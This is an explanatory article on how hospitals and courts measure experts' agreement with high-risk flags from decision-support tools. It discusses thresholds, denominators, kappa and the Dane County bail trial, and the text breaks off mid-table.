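# Expert agreement with high-risk flags as a measure of trust in decision-support systems

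## What the agreement rate measures and why it is taken for trust

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional information about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Many now make predictions. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate or die. Courts use scores for the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or commit a new offence, and child-protection agencies score incoming reports of abuse and neglect. When the estimate is high enough, the system marks the case as high risk, and a doctor, judge or social worker decides what to do.

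The flag agreement rate is the share of flagged cases that the expert also judges or treats as high risk. Organisations that use decision-support tools often report this rate and often present it as a sign of trust. Anyone with access to the log can compute it, but it is harder to interpret, because an expert may agree with a flag while distrusting the tool, or may agree because the danger was obvious before any flag appeared.

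### One case, from score to outcome

Suppose a hospital admits an 81-year-old woman with pneumonia. Overnight, a model uses the age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results in her electronic record to compute a risk score, a 34% probability of death within 30 days. Other hospital models estimate the risk of sepsis or readmission. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes systems ranging from simple rules to machine-learning systems that learn from examples.

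The hospital has set a threshold of 25%, the score at which the system notifies someone. Her score of 34% exceeds it, so the system flags her as high-risk. A doctor reads the flag and clicks "agree" or "disagree", much as with the mortality alert studied in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026). The doctor may then talk with her about what treatment she wants. The record shows whether she is alive thirty days later.

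People choose the threshold for a flag, and their choice affects the agreement rate. At a threshold of 50%, this patient would not be flagged, though nothing about her or the model would have changed. The remaining flags would be for sicker patients, and doctors would probably agree with those more readily. The agreement rate would therefore rise even though no one's opinion of the tool had improved.

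The outcome is also an awkward test of the flag, because it comes after the decision and partly depends on it. Bail decisions follow the same sequence as medical ones, with a judge instead of a doctor, as in a trial that researchers ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a hearing, so no one can find out whether the flag was right.

### The four cells

Every case the model scores falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the system flagged it and whether the expert judged it high risk. The hypothetical numbers below are for a hospital with 1,000 patients.

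| | Expert judges high risk | Expert does not judge high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 80 (agreement with the flag) | 20 (override) | 100 |
| **No flag** | 45 (expert raises the concern alone) | 855 (neither rates the patient high risk) | 900 |

The flag agreement rate uses only the top row, where the expert agreed with 80 of 100 flags, or 80%. The override rate, the share of flags the expert rejects, is 20%. The two rates add up to 100% only if the expert accepts or rejects every flag.

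Nine-tenths of the patients are in the bottom row, and they have no effect on either figure. If doctors had rated 200 unflagged patients as high risk instead of 45, the flag agreement rate would still be 80%, even though that would suggest the model's coverage was poor. Pooling all four cells helps little. Doctor and model then agree on 935 of 1,000 patients, but 855 of those are patients neither rated as high risk. Many logs lack the bottom row anyway, because the system prompts doctors for a response only when it flags a patient.

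The table does not record outcomes, so it cannot be used to determine who was right. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients would die within 30 days without intervention, and the model flags 30 of them. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who would have the predicted outcome without intervention, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of truly low-risk patients whom the model flags, here 70 out of 960, or about 7%. People often confuse the two. A model can flag only 7% of low-risk patients and still be wrong in 70% of its flags, because low-risk patients far outnumber high-risk ones. On a ward where one patient in five would die without intervention, a model with the same false positive rate that also flagged three-quarters of the patients who would die would have a PPV of about 72%.

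The doctors agreed with 80 of every 100 flags, but the PPV was 30%, so only 30 of those 100 were right. Even if the doctors accepted all 30, at least 50 of the flags they accepted were wrong. A high agreement rate therefore does not show that the flags are accurate. Accepting so many wrong flags need not mean that anyone made a mistake, because a threshold of 25% includes many patients who will probably survive, and a hospital may still want them flagged.

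### Trust, reliance and being right

Suppose two doctors on the same ward each click "agree" on a high-risk flag. The log records identical entries, although the doctors differ in whether they trust the tool, rely on it, and are right. The first doctor thinks the tool is poor, but she is at the end of a long shift and disagreeing means typing a reason. She relies on the flag anyway and orders monitoring she would not otherwise have ordered, for a patient who was never in danger. The second doctor trusts the tool but does not rely on it, because he examined his own patient an hour earlier and had already concluded, correctly, that the man was dying.

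Trust is an attitude, the expert's willingness to depend on the tool, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the tool's output change what one decides or examines. Automation researchers have distinguished the two for decades. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator with no time to engage a system may leave it off despite trusting it. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

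Lee and See also held that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. So an agreement rate probably carries some information about trust, but experiments give reason for caution about how much. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, point to a study in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students even relied more on AI than on their human instructors, though they trusted the instructors more, because they found AI socially easier to approach. Such sessions can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is among professionals.

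Researchers have not always separated trust from reliance. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two experiments intended to measure trust. One, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, used the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, a measure similar to the agreement rate. The other, on university admissions, used a questionnaire. Explanations of the algorithm raised trust in the hotel study and left it unchanged in the admissions study, but readers cannot tell whether the findings conflict, because the experimenters measured different things.

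Asking people whether they trust a system at least addresses their attitude toward it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a survey and interview study in acute care, found that 47% of respondents agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. One nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%. I still go through the reasoning myself". A nurse who works this way might agree with nearly every flag despite having limited trust in the system.

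### Responding to alarms and responding to silence

A warning system can lead people to act when the alarm sounds and to stay passive when it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested distinguishing these two effects in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). He called the response to alarms "compliance" and the response to silence "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than the general one used above. In the 2001 experiment, students looking for a visual signal were still responding at the end to warnings that had no validity, so compliance does not require a useful alarm.

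The flag agreement rate measures only compliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment that shows how much this leaves out. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key whenever the gauge went out of range. This happened 40 times over 80 trials. One group worked unaided. The others had an automated alarm, and the experimenters told them which kind of error, if any, to expect from it.

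| Alarm | Failures it caught, of 40 | False alarms | Operators agreed with its alarms | Operators agreed with its silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 96% | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 93% of true alarms, 35% of false ones | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 100% | 82% when silence was right, 5% when it was wrong |

Of the three alarm systems, the one with the highest agreement rate missed four failures in five. Its alarms were never wrong, so operators accepted all of them. But they had little trust in it when it was silent, and watched the gauge closely enough to catch nearly all of the failures it missed. The system prone to false alarms caught every failure, but operators agreed with about 67% of its alarms, counting true and false ones together.

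After a true alarm, students with the perfect system responded in 0.41 seconds, while those with the system prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no alarm at all. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students who had experienced false alarms agreed only after checking the gauge themselves. If so, they agreed with 93% of true alarms while depending on them rather weakly. False alarms also affected how students responded to silence. Even when no alarm was sounding, these students tracked the target worse than those with the perfect system, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. The responses to alarms and to silence are therefore connected, but not closely enough for one to be used as a measure of the other.

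The participants were students reading a dial, and a coloured screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. Doctors may wait weeks to find out, or never do. If anything, this makes the absence of a flag more worrying on a ward. A doctor who skips a second look at a patient because no flag appeared has relied on the tool, perhaps dangerously, without clicking anything that would record it.

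### Why organisations count it anyway

The agreement rate is attractive partly because it is easy to measure. Finding out whether flags were right means following patients for weeks and then arguing about what would have happened without treatment, whereas the expert's click is already in the database. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a monitoring scheme for regulated professions that takes advantage of this. The software records an override whenever an expert explicitly contests a recommendation through the interface, so the institution can look for patterns across thousands of interactions without anyone filling in a form.

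There is also a better reason, which is that a prediction cannot help anyone if nobody acts on it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a model for heart-failure readmissions that met the usual standard on its main performance measure, the area under the curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It can be high even if nobody reads the alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

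People who measure agreement to find out whether anyone heeds a tool can easily start calling it trust, and published papers do. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians overrode 49.3% of the AI diagnoses in a "moderate transparency" category and 14.9% of those in the top category, and the paper credits explainability with improving their trust. But the language model assigned the categories, partly according to whether the clinical record was ambiguous or lacked supporting data. The top category may therefore have held easier cases, in which the diagnosis was more often correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, also lists higher acceptance and fewer overrides among the signs that trust had "translated into appropriate decision-making".

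Medical informatics has had the same problem with alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that override and acceptance rates were among the most common measures. Only three of the reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues write that researchers appeared to treat the rates as proxies for fatigue, though nobody had tested whether they are.

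Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to explain the general problem in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California collected reports of how often test vehicles disengaged from automated driving to describe each company's testing. The reports can't be used to rank the companies by safety, because the companies test on different roads and in different conditions. Similarly, a log of agreement clicks can accurately record how often experts clicked to agree and still be unsuitable as a measure of their trust in the system.

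People want to use an 80% flag agreement rate to judge whether doctors use the tool, whether they are right to, and whether that is changing. Whether doctors use it depends on how many of the accepted cases they would have judged high risk without the flag. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement alone cannot distinguish following the AI from happening to reach the same conclusion. Whether doctors are right to use it depends on which flags they accepted and what would have happened to those patients. A rise from 80% to 90% shows a change in the doctors only if the patients, the threshold and the model stayed roughly the same.

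## Deciding what to count as agreement

A hospital that wants to report how often its doctors agree with high-risk flags must first decide what a doctor has to do to count as agreeing, and what total to divide by. These choices can change the figure by tens of percentage points, even if no doctor does anything differently.

In an invented example, a model scores every patient on a hospital's medical wards each morning and flags those above a threshold, so a patient who stays ill can be flagged several times. In one month, it issues 200 flags about 100 patients. Doctors click "agree" on 120 flags and "disagree" on 30, and leave 50 unanswered. They also rate each patient's risk as mild, moderate or high. The patients' records show who had a goals-of-care conversation (a talk about what the patient wants from treatment) within three days, and whose treatment plan changed.

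| What counts as agreement | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" clicks (120) | 150 answered flags | 80% |
| "Agree" clicks (120) | All 200 flags | 60% |
| Patients with at least one "agree" (70) | 100 patients | 70% |
| Patients with "agree" on their first flag (55) | 100 patients | 55% |
| Patients the doctor rated high risk (40) | 100 patients | 40% |
| Patients who had the conversation (30) | 100 patients | 30% |
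| Patients whose treatment plan changed (20) | 100 patients | 20% |

All seven figures are correct, and a manager could report any of them as "clinician agreement". Defining the flag agreement rate as a share of flagged cases prevents one patient from being counted several times. People could still disagree about which cases count, because "judges or treats as high risk" can mean anything from clicking a button to changing the patient's plan.

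### From a click to a decision

A pilot at Indiana University, *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (2024), shows how much a click can differ from a judgement. The researchers had built a model to predict 30-day mortality for patients transferred from other hospitals. If a patient's score crossed the threshold, the hospitalist (a doctor who looks after inpatients) received a message on the second day of the stay. After seeing the patient, the hospitalist reported whether the patient was at risk of dying within 30 days, whether that risk was mild, moderate or high, and whether they planned a goals-of-care conversation or a consultation with the palliative care team, which specialises in comfort and quality of life.

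The hospitalists agreed that all 42 patients were at risk, but rated 8 as high risk, 17 as moderate and 17 as mild. They planned a conversation or consultation for 9 patients, and 7 of those 9 had a conversation within 72 hours. The agreement rate is therefore 100% when measured by the yes-or-no question, 19% by the doctor's own rating and 21% by intended action.

The hospitalists could have been careful and still answered yes for every patient. A doctor who puts a patient at mild risk of death can truthfully answer yes to "at risk", and few seriously ill transfer patients have a lower risk than that. Saying no may also have been awkward, since the researchers had briefed everyone on the model and some of the researchers worked on the same service. The graded ratings were more informative than the yes-or-no answers, which were the same for every patient and so could not separate those who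 died from those who lived. In the paper's breakdown by outcome, which differs from its main count by one patient, 4 of the 7 patients rated high risk died, compared with 1 of the 18 rated mild.

Counting actions avoids treating an effortless "yes" as agreement. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) counts a response only if the alert led to an action such as an order or a documented diagnosis, and excludes acknowledgements, deferrals and dismissals. But under that rule, a doctor who agrees that a patient is dying and had the end-of-life conversation the day before the alert counts as unresponsive.

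Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, found responses of this kind in a trial at 15 primary care clinics. Their alert followed fixed rules and recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 59.6% of its 1,243 firings, but their override comments included "done" and "already discussed". Recorded responses to medication alerts can mislead in both directions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended". *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reclassified some apparent acceptances because the doctor re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours.

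The kidney alert also shows that accepting an order is different from carrying it out. Doctors ordered the recommended blood test from within the alert at 28.2% of firings but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of firings led to a signed order. Counting only orders placed within the alert would also miss many actions in line with the recommendations. When orders placed anywhere in the record were counted, 49.9% of patients in the alert group received such an action, compared with 34.6% in the group where the alert ran without being shown to doctors. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), which describes a planned test of an overdose-risk flag, addresses part of this problem by reporting accepted orders and orders left unsigned separately.

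The final decision reflects the expert's opinion of the risk even less directly, because other people and considerations affect it. Patients can decline a conversation their doctor wants. A judge may agree that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing but release him because the charge is minor, or detain a defendant she considers low risk because another county has a warrant for him. To find out whether experts agree with the model's risk estimate, the best numerator is their own rating of the same outcome over the same period, on a scale with more than two points. Actions and decisions are better measures of whether flags have any effect.

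### What to divide by

In the invented log, the 80% figure leaves out the 50 flags nobody answered. That is harmless only if doctors would have agreed with those flags about as often as with the rest, which is doubtful. A doctor may skip a flag because it is obviously wrong, or because she has already treated the patient. The agreement rate would be 60% if doctors would have rejected all 50, and 85% if they would have accepted them all. Reporting all three shares (60% agreed, 15% overridden and 25% unanswered) lets readers see how much the rate depends on the unanswered flags.

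When more flags go unanswered, we can learn very little about overall agreement from the answered ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. Even if they had agreed with every alert they acknowledged, the agreement rate across all alerts could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

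Repeated flags give some patients more weight than others in the agreement rate, and the number of repeats depends partly on software settings unrelated to the experts. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026), a study of a warning model for children in intensive care, compared predictions made every hour, every two hours and every twelve hours, with or without a pause in alerts after each one. A hospital that introduces a 24-hour pause removes many repeat alerts from its denominator. If doctors had been dismissing the repeats because they already had the information, the agreement rate goes up.

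Counting patients solves this but requires a rule for combining several answers. If the rule is "at least one agreement", patients with more flags are more likely to count as agreement, because each flag gives the doctor another chance to agree. Using only the first flag avoids this and captures the doctor's response when the information is most likely to be new, but it misses doctors who agree only after a later flag. The overdose protocol includes plans to report acceptance both per alert and per patient, which would let readers see how much repeated alerts change the result. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* counts clinic visits instead, and distinguishes visits where staff discussed quitting from those where they made a referral. For child protection, the natural unit may be the family, because neighbours, teachers and doctors can all report the same household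 in one month, and a single report may name several siblings.

### Asking doctors who cannot see the flag

For *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* (2024), researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston ran eight models on the records of patients who had serious chronic illnesses or were in a care management programme. They flagged a patient if at least one model estimated a 50% or higher chance of death within a year. Each primary care physician then received a list, in random order, of up to ten of their own flagged patients and the same number of unflagged ones. Without being told which patients were flagged, the physicians judged whether a serious illness conversation was appropriate for each.

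| | Conversation appropriate | Conversation not appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 123 | 22 | 145 |
| **No flag** | 56 | 83 | 139 |

The physicians wanted a conversation for 123 of the 145 flagged patients, a flag agreement rate of 85%. They wanted a conversation for 179 patients in total, and the paper's headline figure of 68.7% is the share of those 179 that the tool had flagged. This figure depends on the researchers' decision to make about half the sample flagged patients. If only a tenth had been flagged and physicians had answered at the same rates, it would have fallen to about 19%, while the flag agreement rate would still be 85%.

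Because the physicians could not see the flags, the tool did not influence the 85% figure. It is close to an unaided agreement rate, except that the physicians judged the need for a conversation while the model predicted death. Someone can need the conversation without being likely to die within a year, and physicians wanted one for 40% of the unflagged patients. Of the 22 flagged patients for whom physicians thought a conversation inappropriate, 2 already had palliative care and 1 would have found it too distressing, and neither reason casts doubt on the flag. Counting only the flagged patients who physicians thought had a "high need" for a conversation again gives a much lower figure, 68 patients or 47%.

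The denominator also leaves out some physicians and patients. Of the 66 physicians invited, 46 gave no answers about any patient, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in these conversations. The researchers also excluded patients who had died or whom the physician did not recognise. Seventeen of these patients had been flagged, and some of those flags may have been correct because the patient had died.

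The difference between Indiana's 100% and Brigham's 85% doesn't measure influence, because the patients, prediction periods and questions all differed. The Indiana question was much easier to answer yes to.

### How the interface moves the rate

Many systems require a reason for disagreeing but none for agreeing, which makes agreement the quickest way to clear the screen. Doctors had to choose a reason to override the kidney alert, but they could more easily postpone it by clicking "remind me next visit", and they did so for 14.6% of firings. Samal and colleagues suggest that some may have used the button as a workaround. If so, a hospital that left postponed alerts out of its denominator would be excluding some disagreements.

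Asking people to justify their decisions can also lower the agreement rate while improving their judgement. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports an experiment with students using AI writing suggestions. Students who had to justify their decisions in writing accepted 41% of flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only made selections, and they accepted sound suggestions no less often. A dashboard showing only total acceptance would have shown the drop, but not that it came from flawed suggestions.

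Defaults have a stronger effect because a clinician who does nothing is treated as consenting. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested one in a randomised trial at 15 cancer clinics. When an algorithm identified a patient as eligible for palliative care, the clinician received a message and had 48 hours to opt out, with a request for a reason. Otherwise a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. Clinicians did not opt out for 265 of 296 patients, or 89.5%. That figure includes any clinician who never opened the message, so how many agreed with the algorithm is unknown. Of those 265 patients, 166 accepted the offer. The default evidently changed care, since 130 of the 296 patients, or 43.9%, completed a visit, compared with 8.3% in the clinics without it. In child protection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, makes investigation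 the default for its highest-scoring reports.

When an option is pre-selected, the system can record agreement that nobody intended. The kidney alert came with its medication order already ticked, and the researchers found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have signed the order by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on her list that she had never taken.

Forcing a response prevents non-response but doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about the answer. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), an alert about sinusitis interrupted prescribers 3,037 times, and they bypassed it 58 times. The median time to acknowledge it was seven seconds. The share of patients with optimal prescriptions rose from 7% to 30%. Seven seconds may be plenty for choosing a standard antibiotic, but it would be very little time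 to reconsider whether a patient is dying.

An interface can also change how much evidence people want before they call a case high risk. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an interface that gives users a recommendation with one organised around hypotheses. The choice of interface shifted users' decision thresholds but didn't change how well they told cases apart, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Two hospitals with the same model and equally skilled doctors could therefore report different agreement rates because they use different interfaces.

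### Raising the threshold

The threshold can greatly affect the agreement rate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients at a threshold of 25%. Fifty have scores from 25% to 34%, and doctors agree with 30 of those flags. Thirty have scores from 35% to 49%, and doctors agree with 24. The remaining twenty score 50% or more, and doctors agree with 19. The agreement rate is 73% at this threshold, but it would be 86% at a threshold of 35% and 95% at a threshold of 50%.

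At a threshold of 50%, the tool also fails to flag 54 patients whom the doctors themselves considered high risk, and the 95% figure does not reflect this. Hospitals using the same product can set different thresholds. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the University of Michigan's hospital set its sepsis alert at a score of 6, while the vendor recommended 5 to 8. Comparing agreement within score bands, instead of across all flags, removes much of the problem.

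### Correcting for chance

Even an expert who marked cases at random would agree with some flags. The usual correction for this chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which treats the model and the expert as two raters and neither as the standard of truth.

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 cases as high risk, the expert marks 100 as high risk, and 60 cases are on both lists. Flag agreement is 60%, because the expert agrees with 60 of the model's 100 flags. Each list has 40 cases that the other lacks, which leaves 860 cases on neither list. The model and expert therefore agree on 920 of the 1,000 cases, so overall agreement is 92%.

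Now suppose the two lists were unrelated. The expert would still mark a tenth of all cases, including a tenth of the flagged ones, so about 10 cases would appear on both lists. About 810 would appear on neither, because each rater passes over 90% of cases and 90% of 90% is 81%. Chance alone would therefore produce 82% overall agreement. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

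κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When both raters flag the same number of cases, kappa can be calculated from the flagged cases alone. Chance would have produced 10% agreement on flags, and the two raters reached 60%. They therefore gained 50 of the 90 percentage points possible above chance, a kappa of about 0.56.

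Kappa depends on how common high-risk judgements are, a long-standing complaint that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses. If model and expert each marked 300 of the 1,000 cases and shared 180, flag agreement would still be 60%, but kappa would drop to 0.43. Verbal labels for kappa add little. Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary.

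The Brigham paper describes its agreement as substantial based on Gwet's agreement coefficient, which it reports as 0.640. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for that coefficient. Cohen's kappa for the Brigham table is about 0.45, and the standard formula for Gwet's coefficient gives about 0.46 on the same counts. It is unclear how the researchers arrived at 0.640.

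Whichever coefficient a hospital uses, it removes only the agreement expected if the two raters' judgements were unrelated. *Beyond kappa* explains that Cohen's formula makes this assumption. A doctor's judgement and a model's prediction are correlated because both depend on the same signs, such as low blood pressure and laboratory results. The prediction may also depend on what the doctor has already decided. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic and administrative data, such as the charges that clinicians' orders generate on the first day. The models predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full medical record.

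Kamran and colleagues found a similar dependence in the sepsis model at Michigan. Its area under the curve was 0.87 over whole hospital stays, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment suggesting they suspected sepsis. Some of the fall may reflect how little data exists early in a stay. Still, a doctor who has just ordered a blood culture because she suspects sepsis will probably agree with a sepsis flag that appears an hour later, and her agreement will be counted as better than chance when kappa is calculated.

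The Brigham physicians had a kappa of 0.45 with a tool whose flags they never saw. In the example of 1,000 cases, the 60 shared cases would give a kappa of 0.56 whether the expert had studied every flag or seen none of them.

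## Finding out how often experts would have agreed anyway

To find out how much a flag influences doctors, we would need to know what they would have said about the same patients without it. Suppose we knew this for 100 flagged patients.

| | Would judge high risk without the flag | Would not judge high risk without the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges high risk after seeing the flag** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
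| **Does not judge high risk after seeing the flag** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The flag agreement rate is 80%. Without the flag, doctors would have judged 68 of these patients high risk, so the unaided agreement rate is 68%. The difference between the two is the flag's influence:

flag agreement rate = unaided agreement rate + influence

80% = 68% + 12 points

Influence is a net figure, here 12 cases, because the flag led doctors to agree in 15 cases where they otherwise would not have, and to disagree in 3 where they otherwise would have agreed. A flag can lead to disagreement if, for example, a doctor who was already worried about a patient sees a score barely above the threshold and relaxes.

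A hospital that shows every flag records only decisions made with the flag, which are the 80 agreements and 20 disagreements in the right-hand column. Without the flag, doctors might have agreed 78% of the time, so that the flag added 2 points, or 40% of the time, so that it added 40. The unaided rate could even be 85%, if flags put doctors off more often than they persuaded them. Collecting more months of data would not help, because doctors would still see the flag every time. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that estimating a tool's effect on judges requires comparing decisions made with and without it.

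An expert's own account may also fail to show whether they would have made the same decision without the tool. PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing in Dane County where the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence wanted the man released without payment. The presiding official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", the county's risk tool. The tool may well have changed his decision, but he might also have released the man without it.

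### The Dane County bail trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime if released. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information to recommend either a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. A cash bail recommendation can be treated as a high-risk flag, and the judge agrees with it by setting cash bail.

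*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the last digit of the case number was even. The researchers therefore knew what the tool recommended even when the judge did not, and could compare flagged cases in both groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 cases.

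| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **All cases** | | **943** | **948** |

Without the PSA, the judge set cash bail in 149 of the 344 cases where the tool recommended it, an unaided agreement rate of 43.3%. With the PSA, the judge did so in 173 of 335, a flag agreement rate of 51.6%. The influence is therefore 8.3 percentage points. Its standard error follows from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

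√(0.433 × 0.567 / 344 + 0.516 × 0.484 / 335) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 1 to 16 points. The PSA probably influenced these decisions, but the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from trivial to fairly large.

At the unaided rate, the judge would have set cash bail in about 145 of the 335 flagged cases without the printout, so about five-sixths of the 173 agreements would have occurred anyway. Someone who saw only the 51.6% figure might wrongly conclude that the judge followed the tool half the time.

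The PSA changed the judge's decision in at least about 15% of the flagged cases where the judge would otherwise have gone against the recommendation, apart from sampling error. Those cases made up 56.7% of all flagged cases, and the PSA raised agreement by a net 8.3 percentage points. If it never led the judge away from cash bail, it changed the decision in 8.3 of every 56.7 such cases, or about 15%. If it sometimes did, it must have led the judge to impose cash bail more often to produce the same net increase. For example, if it led the judge away from cash bail in 5 of every 100 flagged cases, it led the judge to impose it in 13.3, or about 23% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

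The same comparison works for low-risk recommendations. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge chose one in 510 of 599 cases without the PSA (85.1%) and 543 of 613 with it (88.6%). The estimated influence is 3.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 7.2, so the PSA may have had no effect. Agreement also had less room to rise than for high-risk recommendations. If the PSA never led the judge to choose cash bail in these cases, it changed about 23% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against its recommendation. That share is larger than for high-risk recommendations, but very uncertain.

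With the PSA, cash bail became more common in flagged cases and less common in the others. These changes nearly cancelled out, with the judge setting cash bail in 25.2% of all cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. This helps explain why Imai and colleagues, analysing nearly the same data, found little overall impact on the judge's decisions. Looking only at the total number of people given cash bail would miss the PSA's influence on flagged cases. Across all cases, agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points.

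The 8.3 points measure the effect of the whole printout, which listed both the recommendation and the criminal history behind the scores. A judge might have paid more attention to an old missed hearing because it appeared on the page. Lawyers on both sides also received the PSA and could use it in their arguments.

### What the extra agreement achieved

The judge agreed with the tool more often but did not become significantly more accurate. In the journal version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested for one. No one can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment still allowed the researchers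 to estimate the difference in errors between the two groups. They also estimated that following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, so a higher agreement rate was not clearly desirable.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 55% received cash bail when the PSA was available and 42% when it was not. Most of the increase was in bail of $500 or less. The overall rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without. The researchers' best guess is that the scores separated high-risk people from low-risk ones poorly, and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that the bail decision would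 change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided with and without the PSA in the interim analysis, so differences between judges cannot explain the result. The summary of the final report refers to "Commissioners", so more than one person may have presided over the full trial. The trial took place in one county, and a judge elsewhere might ignore the PSA or follow it far more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, so the Dane County result is not unusual.

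The county stopped randomising after two and a half years. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. After that, the county could still calculate how often judges agreed with the PSA, but it no longer had a comparison group to show how often they would have agreed without it.

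### Other ways to estimate the unaided rate

Few organisations can run a trial like this one, but there are several ways to estimate what experts would have done without the flag.

| Design | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the expert first, then show the flag | Two answers per case and a delayed warning | Experts stick to their first answer, so influence looks too small |
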